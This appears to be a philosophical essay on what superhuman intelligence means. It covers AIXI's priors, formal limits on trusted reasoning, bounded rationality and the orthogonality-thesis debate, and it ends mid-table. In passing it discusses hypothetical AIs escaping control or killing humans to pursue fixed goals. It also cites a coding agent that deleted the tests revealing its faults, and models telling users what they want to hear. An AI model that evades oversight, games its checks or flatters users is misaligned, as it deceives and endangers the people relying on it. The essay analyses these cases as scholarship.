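Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. AIXI is "Bayes-optimal" with respect to its prior, in the terms of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). An agent built for one particular environment can still get a higher reward than AIXI there.

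AIXI therefore makes mistakes. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note, and saying no loses it. After twelve rounds any sensible player would say yes again, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. AIXI would presumably be shot too. It would have given the true hypothesis some weight from the start, but it would have given about as much to the opposite hypothesis, in which the questioner shoots anyone who says no to the thirteenth note. The programs for the two hypotheses are about the same length and fit the first twelve rounds equally well, so the two dangers roughly cancel, and AIXI follows the simple rule that yes wins the note. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence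 lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed, given what the agent knows, even when they fail.

Nobody with the same information could have predicted that mistake, so it is not like a cognitive bias. For pure prediction, the number of mistakes is also limited. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem about Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses. When it predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The guarantee for action is weaker, because AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it might have taken. Similarly, a commuter who always takes the bus may learn its timetable without ever finding out that the tram is faster.

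### When the starting point changes

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn these rewards in them:

| Environment | Length in bits | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Third | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.55, and agent B scores 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.525, so A ranks as more intelligent. On another reference machine, the third environment might have the shortest program and the first the longest. With the lengths reversed, the same two agents score 0.2875 for A and 0.675 for B, so B ranks as more intelligent.

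A well-known theorem shows that switching machines adds at most a constant to any description length, namely the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter in the description of a long novel. But the length is an exponent in the score, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary computable policy, such as doing nothing, as long as that policy offers some reward. They describe an environment that behaves like an ordinary world while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, an outcome they call hell. On some reference machines, the program for this environment is so short that it gets a weight of ½, while all the original hypotheses together share a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.01,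 AIXI starts out at odds of 100 to 1 in favour of hell. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if the reward under every other hypothesis were the maximum of 1. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is more than 0.01. The odds never change, because hell and the ordinary worlds produce the same observations until the agent departs from the policy, which AIXI never does.

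If the policy is to predict one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI with this "dogmatic prior" also gets one in three, which is worse than random guessing. In a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a bad prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the original machine. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on a suitably chosen machine.

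The stupid AIXI reasons correctly at every step, updating by Bayes' rule and maximising expected reward. But its prior leads it to avoid some harmless actions, so it never learns that they are harmless. An ideal reasoner therefore seems to need a starting point that these rules of reasoning don't supply.

Comparing agents separately in each environment, without weighting the environments, does not show which agent is better overall. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent outperforms another across all computable environments. At the first point where two agents act differently, some environment rewards one action forever and punishes the other, so no policy is dominated, even a foolish one. A general system can still be better than people at every human task, because lists of human tasks leave out such environments.

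### The case for the universal prior

Genewein and colleagues reply that the prior and the Bayesian updating can both be justified from first principles, so neither is arbitrary. The prior's justification comes from algorithmic information theory. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They propose allowing only simple reference machines, and they expect the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also found that the ranking of some very simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

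Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. One of these machines makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifespan, and every program for it has more bits than that lifespan has steps. But nobody has managed to define a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried looking for machines that other machines can easily imitate, but the attempt failed because the averages it relied on do not converge. Requiring a short translation between the chosen machine and an agreed one still leaves the agreed machine to be chosen. The requirement also doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine, which, with ε = 0.01, can run any program of the original machine with at most seven extra bits.

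A different remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever settling on the best actions, and that adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling eases the problem. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true, so sooner or later it breaks the taboo. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, another exploring agent, approaches the best possible average performance whatever its prior, but has to take actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of average performance by walking into a trap, because every action there is equally good.

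The defenders are probably right that no ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic prior by accident. If evidence is plentiful and mistakes are reversible, agents with different sensible priors should also come to agree about much of what they observe. But the defence gives no rule for deciding which priors are sensible. A definition of superhuman intelligence based on an ideal reasoner has to specify its prior, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a real system's prior is a sensible one.

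### An ideal that no machine can reach

AIXI is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output would require testing all the shorter programs, and no general method can tell which of them run forever. Planning would be infeasible even without this obstacle, because choosing between just two actions a hundred times gives about 10³⁰ possible sequences.

Computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. The proof in Leike and Hutter uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during, for example, its first million steps. After that the agent can do anything, since distant rewards count for little. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody could fill it in. Other algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for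 steady gains.

The score is hard to measure for the same reason. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say it can be computed only "asymptotically", as the limit of ever longer calculations, so it is not straightforward to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had argued earlier that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although they can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

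AIXI also has no hypothesis that describes a world containing AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. Hutter assumes that a computer could in principle calculate everything in nature, including human minds. If he is right, one of AIXI's hypotheses describes the actual world, but only because that world doesn't contain AIXI.

In the formal set-up, the agent is outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. A real system runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, where a power cut can stop it and a technician can change its program. The mathematics allows an environment to stop sending observations, which can be interpreted as the agent's death, so AIXI could learn to avoid whatever tends to stop them. But it has no hypothesis in which the observations stopped because the computer running its own reasoning was unplugged.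 Two AIXIs playing against each other would have a similar problem, because neither's hypotheses would include the other, and the proof of optimality would not cover either of them. The ideal is therefore least informative about how a system should reason about itself, which it must do to check its own conclusions for bias.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Questions about oneself also cause trouble for machines that someone could build. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three properties in their title. The result depends on special definitions:

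- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system S must determine whether programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program G that runs S on G itself. G then loops forever if S answers that G stops, and stops at once if S gives any other answer.

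S would be wrong whether it output that G stops or that G runs forever. An accurate S must therefore output "don't know", and then G stops. Anyone who trusts S can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, so people have solved a problem that S can't.

The same thing can happen to a person. Imagine that Anna, who never says anything false, is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?" Either answer would be false, so she has to keep quiet. A bystander can then correctly say that she won't answer no, but that doesn't make the bystander cleverer than Anna.

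The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see mathematical truths that no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from this older argument and don't claim that human reasoning is superior. Their theorem needs the assumption of trust. Without it, people have no proof that G stops, because every step of the proof depends on S being accurate.

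A better system that can deal with G has the same limit, since somebody can write a new G for it. The limit also applies to finite computations. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that people who trust the system can easily prove won't stop within *T* steps, but the system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *T* steps itself. A third version of the limit applies to a system that must always finish its work but may state probabilities, as long as they are within 0.25 of the truth. There is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system has to abstain on it.

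All these cases are self-referential and worst-case, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system with such blind spots could solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their theorem does rule out one very strong definition, which requires a system that matches people on *every* problem and that they rightly trust never to make a false claim. It doesn't rule out definitions that require only "virtually all" tasks. It also gives no reason to expect human biases in a machine, because saying "don't know" about G is very different from accepting the cigarette argument.

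### Generality relative to a range of tasks

The Legg–Hutter score covers all computable environments. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) instead defines general intelligence relative to a chosen family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a performance measure, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. An agent must satisfy nine conditions. The breadth condition requires it to reach a set level of performance on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

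An agent can qualify as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. If δ is 5%, an agent that fails 1% of the tasks in one office meets the condition there, but it doesn't meet it in another office where it fails 10%. Majumdar concludes that "A is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution. The formal proof is thin, because it only compares a distribution made up entirely of a task the agent does well with one made up entirely of a task it does badly, but it is enough to establish the logical point.

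The proof does not support Majumdar's claim that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can destroy generality. It mixes in a task that the agent fails, and that task's share must exceed δ, the tolerated failure rate. If δ is 5%, the distribution must shift by more than 5%. An agent that already failed 4% of the time could lose its generality through a shift of about 1%, but one that failed far less often could not. Another theorem amounts to the claim that a guarantee of robustness fails if some disturbance worsens performance on even a few tasks, but its proof works only if the guarantee tolerates no failures.

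Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs, to argue that no program could examine any agent's code and always decide correctly whether the agent is an AGI. This seems to matter mainly for open-ended families of tasks. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit, an examiner could run the agent on all of them.

Freedom from error likewise depends on which arguments the system faces. The imagined research system might misjudge one argument in a thousand in its daily work, but most of the arguments an experimenter chooses for their believable conclusions and bad logic. Anyone who claims that a system is free of human error therefore needs to specify whether they mean on the arguments it usually meets or on those a clever opponent could find.

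### Reasoning well with limited time

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing limits out of their definition. They argue that such limits need no mention if they are a basic part of reality, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. These arguments are persuasive for ranking performances but less helpful for judging mistakes, as in Savage's example of the bet on a remote digit of π.

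The computer scientist Stuart Russell dealt with this problem in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997) by judging programs instead of single actions. Perfect rationality, which is out of reach for any physical agent, demands the best action at every moment, given what the agent has observed. A weaker standard only asks for a program that would reach the right action eventually, which is no comfort to a chess player whose clock has run out. Russell prefers bounded optimality. For a machine *M*, a class of environments *E* and a measure of success *U*, the bounded-optimal program is

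*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*), over all programs *l* that *M* can run,

where *V* is the success that the program can expect. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is the best. Finding it may be extremely hard.

Suppose a chess program has ten seconds for each move. A thorough program would find the best move 95% of the time but needs a minute, while a quick one finds it 80% of the time in one second. If these are the only two programs, the quick one is bounded-optimal even though it misses the best move one time in five. On a machine ten times faster, the thorough program needs only six seconds. The quick program would still make the same moves, but its extra errors would now be avoidable.

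### When a bias saves effort

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply this idea to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). The researcher starts with the problem the mind has to solve and a guess about which basic operations it can use and how much time and effort each one takes. The researcher then works out which procedure would best balance accuracy against time and effort, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they match, an apparent bias may be a sign that people are using limited time well.

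Their main example is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to the number it started from. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

A small model shows how anchoring could be sensible. Someone guessing the length of an elephant's pregnancy might start from the human figure of about 40 weeks and adjust upwards. Suppose that everything the person knows, taken together, supports an answer of 96 weeks, and that each adjustment closes half of the remaining gap. After *n* adjustments the answer is still 56/2^*n* weeks too low. If each week of error costs one point and each adjustment costs *c* points, the total cost is 56/2^*n* + *cn*, and the best place to stop depends on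 *c*:

| Cost of one adjustment | Best number of adjustments | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 89 weeks |
| 0.5 | 6 | 95.1 weeks |
| 0.005 | 13 | 95.99 weeks |

When adjustments take time, it is best to stop seven weeks short. The error is systematic, since anyone who knows the starting point can predict its direction. But this person could not have done better overall by thinking for longer. So an agent can make the best possible use of its time and still not be efficient relative to an observer who has more time.

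One worry is that a researcher can excuse any mistake by claiming that avoiding it would have taken too much time or effort. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues addressed this in 2018 with an experiment that separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted their estimates less from the starting number when the penalty for time was high, and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they had come up with that number themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. This supports the view that people choose how far to adjust, but it doesn't explain why anyone should start from a number produced by a wheel of fortune. The older description of that as "bias" still looks right.

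Anchoring is one case in the wider dispute over what counts as an error. Stanovich and West, in *Individual differences in reasoning*, list four ways to explain a wrong answer without calling people irrational. It might be a momentary slip, the person might lack the mental capacity for the right answer, the experimenter might be using the wrong standard, or the person might have understood the task differently. For example, someone who accepts the cigarette argument might think the question is whether its conclusion is true, which would make their answer reasonable. Stanovich and West compared how the same people did on many classic tasks. They found that slips explained little of the gap between people's answers and the standard ones, and that limited capacity explained a good deal of it on several tasks. On some others, the pattern of answers suggested that the standard was wrong or that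 another reading of the task was fair, so the dispute has no single answer for all biases.

The limits that excuse human errors don't automatically excuse a machine's. If an adjustment takes a machine a thousandth of the resources it takes a person, the last line of the table applies, and an answer of 89 weeks would be a mistake. Any human shortcut found in such a system, including anchoring, would have to be justified by the system's own resource limits. On a question that did exhaust its resources, the same system could be bounded-optimal and still give a predictably biased answer. "Free of human error" could mean that a system never departs from logic and probability theory, a standard no machine can meet on every question, or that it makes no mistake that a better program could have avoided on the same hardware in the same time.

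## Whether greater intelligence includes wisdom about goals

The mathematical ideals of reasoning take the agent's goal as given. AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives, and a bounded-optimal program does as well as it can by a measure of success that somebody else chose. If AIXI were rewarded for counting the grains of sand on a beach, it would count them very well. Most people would say that an adult who spent their life doing this had made some kind of mistake, even if the count was perfect. Whether great intelligence would protect a system from such a mistake depends partly on what "intelligence" means.

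### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that greater intelligence would not include wisdom about goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. He treats intelligence and final goals as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. A superintelligence could therefore want only to calculate more digits of π, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

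Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly. He argues similarly that even if there are moral facts, and fully understanding them would move anyone to act, an agent might plan perfectly but lack whatever it takes to understand them.

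Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, thinks that even "intelligence" has too many connotations. His *General Purpose Intelligence* suggests "efficiency" instead, meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. (This differs from efficiency relative to people, which concerns predictable errors.) The new word makes the thesis much less surprising, because few people would expect a very efficient machine to have good goals just because it was efficient.

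Armstrong also points out that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore defends a narrower claim that excludes unmanageably complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

His main argument starts from AIXI, which works with any reward. Nobody can build AIXI, but we can imagine a similar agent using its vast resources to design a buildable system with the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no efficient system could have a certain goal must hold that this agent would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years to try. This is a strong argument that great ability can serve any goal, but it is less informative about whether a system that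 could examine its goal would keep it.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the usual arguments establish only a very weak claim, and that "orthogonality" is a poor name for it. Almost any combination of height and weight is possible in an adult, but tall people still tend to weigh more. Similarly, intelligent systems might usually have good goals even though some could have terrible ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis carefully, as the claim that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

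Evidence from people fits this reading. Armstrong lists scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton), and includes Philipp Lenard, a physicist who supported the Nazis. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported them. Both can be right, since a tendency allows exceptions. But neither draws on a careful sample, and even a real tendency among people might not extend to machines.

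### Two kinds of intelligence in one argument

Many writers use the orthogonality thesis to argue that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their objection runs as follows:

1. The argument for extinction risk needs the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control.
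2. A system could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, of the kind that people have.
3. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.
4. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal and does not question the goal.
5. So the claim about control and the orthogonality thesis concern different kinds of intelligence, and the two do not combine into a valid argument.

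Müller and Cannon support the second step with chess. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to think outside the game and realise that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. An adult playing a small child also thinks outside the game when she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. They ask why a system that could think of seizing the electricity supply could not also think about the point of playing.

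Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about extinction expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet these people do not seem to expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of conclusion but not the second. If they are right, a superhuman general intelligence would have some wisdom about goals simply because it was general.

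The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he says he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can, but he expects it to revise them only rarely.

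Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better", and while deciding, its criterion is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will nearly always produce more paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the maximiser would agree to change.

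He answers the Go example by separating two possible meanings of "accessible". The program can consider any thought that a person can. But intelligence also involves rejecting false conclusions, so a very intelligent system would not decide that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means "better for winning at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better is false when doing so makes no difference to the game, and the program is right to reject that claim.

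This answer assumes that "better" is relative to the agent's own goal. Häggström admits that most of his reasoning would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. He also admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because he assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

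Answering critics in an online discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon took the orthogonality thesis to imply that an agent cannot even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. A commenter replied that an agent can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. Another offered a computable relative of AIXI as an example of a superintelligent agent with a fixed goal, and Müller and Cannon agreed with the reply that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all. They conceded that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that an agent might need some unchangeable goal in order to judge the rest. They also suggested that reflection on goals would not have random results, though such results could still be bad.

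Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds against a hasty version of the extinction argument. A system that outperforms people at virtually all cognitive tasks must be good at reasoning about goals, so a defence of orthogonality that covers only planning skill does not automatically cover such a system. But the argument can use a single sense of "intelligence" throughout. If the word means broad ability, including ability at moral reasoning, the orthogonality thesis claims that even a system with that ability could have more or less any final goal. The argument can combine this version of the thesis with the claim about control. The thesis might still be false, but the third step does not refute it, because a system that can revise its goals might not do so. Müller and Cannon reply that people do sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones, but this shows only that general intelligence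 allows such revision, not that it always leads to it.

Häggström's reply is also limited, because it works best for an agent that judges everything by one fixed final goal. A system whose training left it with several conflicting aims might be more like a person, who can use some aims to criticise others. Reflection might well change such a system, but its intelligence alone would not determine the direction.

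The critic who found three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a broader version of the same charge. According to this critic, Bostrom sometimes uses the word to mean the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, sometimes a single measurable quantity, and sometimes skill at prediction and planning. The critic says Bostrom needs the first meaning to argue that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, the second to argue that its intelligence would then grow exponentially, and the third to argue that its goals could be absurd.

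The second meaning does not follow from the first, because separate abilities need not grow at the same rate. The step from the first to the third is less of a problem, because prediction and planning are among the tasks that people perform, so a system with the first kind of intelligence also has the third. The critic finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a system that could ponder moral dilemmas, interpret poetry and examine its own desires would remain convinced that it had reason only to make paperclips. But such a system could make paperclips without believing that it had reason only to make them.

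### Knowing what is good and being moved by it

A system could give better answers to moral questions than any philosopher and use them only to predict what philosophers will say. Similarly, a non-religious scholar of religious law may know exactly when a fast begins and what breaks it, and believers may rightly trust her answers more than their own. But she does not fast herself, and further study of the law would not necessarily change that.

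*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that language models show consistently high moral understanding, which makes them less likely to cause harm by taking a badly worded request literally. The paper concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would misread its instructions as crudely as a machine that dismantles the Earth because it was told to make paperclips. This is a good reply to stories about misunderstanding, but it doesn't address a system that understands its instructions perfectly and pursues a different goal.

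One argument against the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and skill at moral reasoning depend on each other. Dung replies that this is a misreading of the thesis, which separates intelligence from goals. A system could need moral understanding to deal with people at all, as a successful swindler does. Another argument relies on moral internalism, the view that judging an action right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Dung thinks this argument rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. On a modest version of internalism, the motivation may be weak, and Bostrom notes that an agent with a strong enough standing desire could follow that desire instead.

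*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues against separating intelligence from goals. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Any learner plausibly needs values of some kind, if only to decide what deserves attention. But wolves, octopuses and people all evolved, and they value different things. The argument makes intelligence without any values look unlikely, but it doesn't show which values a machine would have.

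Keeping a foolish goal is therefore hard to classify as an error. The system that counts sand may have no false beliefs, even about morality, and may choose the best means to its end. It would then satisfy both epistemic and instrumental rationality. It makes a mistake only if there is a further standard for final goals, and a definition of superhuman intelligence as reasoning without human error has to specify whether it includes one.

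### What wisdom would add

Psychologists who study wisdom mostly describe it as something more practical than knowing the right final goals. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) analyses it as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which analytic techniques cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves values that cannot be compared on one scale, or because the choice may change the chooser's own preferences. It may also be impossible to list the possible outcomes, the situation may be unlike anything the chooser has experienced, or finding the best answer may simply take too much computation.

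Wise people use rules of thumb for such problems, such as "avoid the worst case". They also use metacognition, the monitoring and control of their own thinking, to notice when they lack information, decide which rule to follow when two conflict, and reject results that are too absurd to accept. In one example from Johnson and colleagues, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior doctor who knows more about the patient's history. The cardiologist recognises that "trust whoever knows most" applies here rather than "trust your own judgement", though both are sensible rules.

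Metacognition would help the imagined researcher that can explain belief bias and still accepts the cigarette argument, because it would prompt a check at the right moment. Johnson and colleagues expect metacognition to make a wise AI less biased, because the AI would look for gaps in its training data and correct for them. Like Lieder and Griffiths, they think many human biases may come from saving effort, and a machine with more computing power might need to save less. But they also say rules of thumb work well when information is missing, however much computing power a machine has, so its wisdom might be quite like ours.

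Wise metacognition is an ability, so a definition that compares AI with people on virtually all cognitive tasks should include it. But an AI with this ability might still lack good goals. Johnson and colleagues hope the two would go together, because people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, but that is a correlation in humans and may not hold for AI. An adviser who knows the limits of his knowledge and listens to many points of view will serve a tyrant better than a conceited adviser will. Johnson and colleagues themselves ask whether people could use wise AI for malicious ends, and how anyone would know if its wisdom exceeded ours.

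In the position paper *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) distinguishes intelligence, which means pursuing a given goal, from wisdom, which means questioning whether anyone should pursue it at all. Chang wants AI systems to have a separate layer that determines, before the system acts, how far ahead it considers consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses it treats as irreversible. People would keep the authority to revise the values in this layer.

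The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would consider these things anyway, because they affect its success. Chang calls this the "intelligence-completeness thesis" and replies that working harder at a fixed goal gives a system no authority to question that goal. His reply follows from his definition of intelligence, so it won't persuade anyone who defines the word more broadly. He also appeals to the orthogonality thesis, but someone who thinks intelligence brings wisdom will reject that thesis too.

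His examples arguably favour the objection. A patient takes painkillers for a bad back and so ignores the injury causing the pain. A coding agent, told to clean up a software project, deletes the tests that would have revealed its faults. But the patient wanted a healthy back, and whoever instructed the agent presumably wanted working software. Better understanding would have helped in both cases without any change of goal. Chang finally argues that faults such as telling users what they want to hear have persisted as language models have become far more capable. This is evidence that greater capability does not quickly remove such faults. However, it does not isolate the effect of capability because, as he says, training on human preferences can reward agreeable answers.

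Chang admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp. A clearer distinction is between the parts of wisdom that help a planner achieve its goal and the parts that don't. Foresight and caution about irreversible losses help with nearly any goal, so we should expect a very capable planner to have them. Concern for people whose welfare doesn't affect the goal gives the planner no such help, so skill at planning is no reason to expect it.

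### Whether "intelligent" is already a value judgement

Calling someone intelligent usually both describes and praises them. For this reason, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health or well-being. They argue that anyone who defines or measures it has to decide which behaviour is desirable. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for example, refers to "economically valuable work" and so treats other work as less important. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without explaining why.

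They apply the same analysis to the idea that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. In their view, this is a choice of definition rather than a discovery, and one could instead count the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. Designers who adopt the first definition will tend to build machines that cannot question their instructions, while the second would lead to machines that might object. Which definition is better depends on what we want from machines.

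A natural reply is to give "intelligence" a technical sense that leaves out wisdom about goals. Physics does the same with "work". A porter who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it in the physicist's sense, even though he is working in the ordinary sense. Bostrom and Armstrong use "intelligence" as a technical term of this kind. Bostrom wants to work out what different systems would do, and a system can be extremely powerful while failing every moral test.

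Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that supposedly neutral definitions stay neutral. The best scale for measuring progress in AI may not be the best one for assessing its risks, and the best scale for risks depends on which risks matter most. They draw a comparison with the levels engineers use to grade self-driving cars, which were meant to provide a common vocabulary but which critics argue also promoted one vision of the future of transport.

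The technical sense serves Bostrom's purpose because, once he has fixed the meaning, whether a paperclip maximiser could plan well doesn't depend on anyone's values. But he can't show that this narrow meaning is right for "superhuman general intelligence" just by stipulating it, because the right meaning depends on what the term is for. Someone assessing danger has good reason to prefer the narrow meaning, since it keeps a system's goals as a separate question. It is riskier for someone deciding whose advice to follow. People who hear that a machine is more intelligent than any human may conclude that it knows best what they should do, and the technical sense doesn't support that conclusion. A definition that included good judgement about goals would support it better, but its author would have to say what makes one goal better than another.

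## Idealised judges in value theory

Idealisation is a way to explain what makes one goal better than another without assuming that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes. It defines a good goal for a person as one they would choose if they were a better judge, with certain improvements in knowledge and reasoning. If this method works, "reasoning without human error" covers goals as well as beliefs, because a mistaken goal is one that this improved judge would reject.

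The method is attractive because people can want things that wouldn't benefit them and fail to want things that would. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also imagines having no desire to try pineapple, though he would love it if he did. In both cases, what the person would want if they knew more is a better guide to what would benefit them. John Stuart Mill similarly compares two things by which one people prefer, moral considerations aside, once they are fully acquainted with both.

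Idealisation also keeps a person's good dependent on something in that person, which Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds appealing. If a theory implied that stamp collecting was good for a woman who would never care about stamps, however much she learned about them, she could reasonably ask why she should take any interest in her good as the theory defined it.

Facts can correct moral judgements too. The encyclopedia entry *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* says it would be peculiar to disapprove of an act while believing oneself mistaken about the non-moral facts. A man who shouts at a woman for stealing a bicycle will normally stop when he learns that it is hers.

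### Three improved judges

Some philosophers read David Hume and Adam Smith as early ideal observer theorists. Kawall calls Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the view. For Firth, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them. It is consistent, has no personal stake and feels no passion for or against anyone, but is otherwise a normal human being. The observer doesn't start with knowledge of *moral* facts, because Firth would then be defining "right" as what someone who knows what is right would approve of.

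Peter Railton's theory concerns a person's own good rather than what is right. He imagines an adviser who is the same person, but with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to ends. The person's good is what this adviser would want his actual self to want. What the adviser wants for himself would be a poor guide, because a tourist lost in Lisbon needs a map and his fully informed self does not.

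In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith uses a fully rational self to define what a person has reason to do. This self has all relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and it deliberates correctly, which includes adjusting its desires until they fit together. Smith also claims that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same thing done in the same circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there are no such reasons.

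| | Firth's observer | Railton's adviser | Smith's rational self |
|---|---|---|---|
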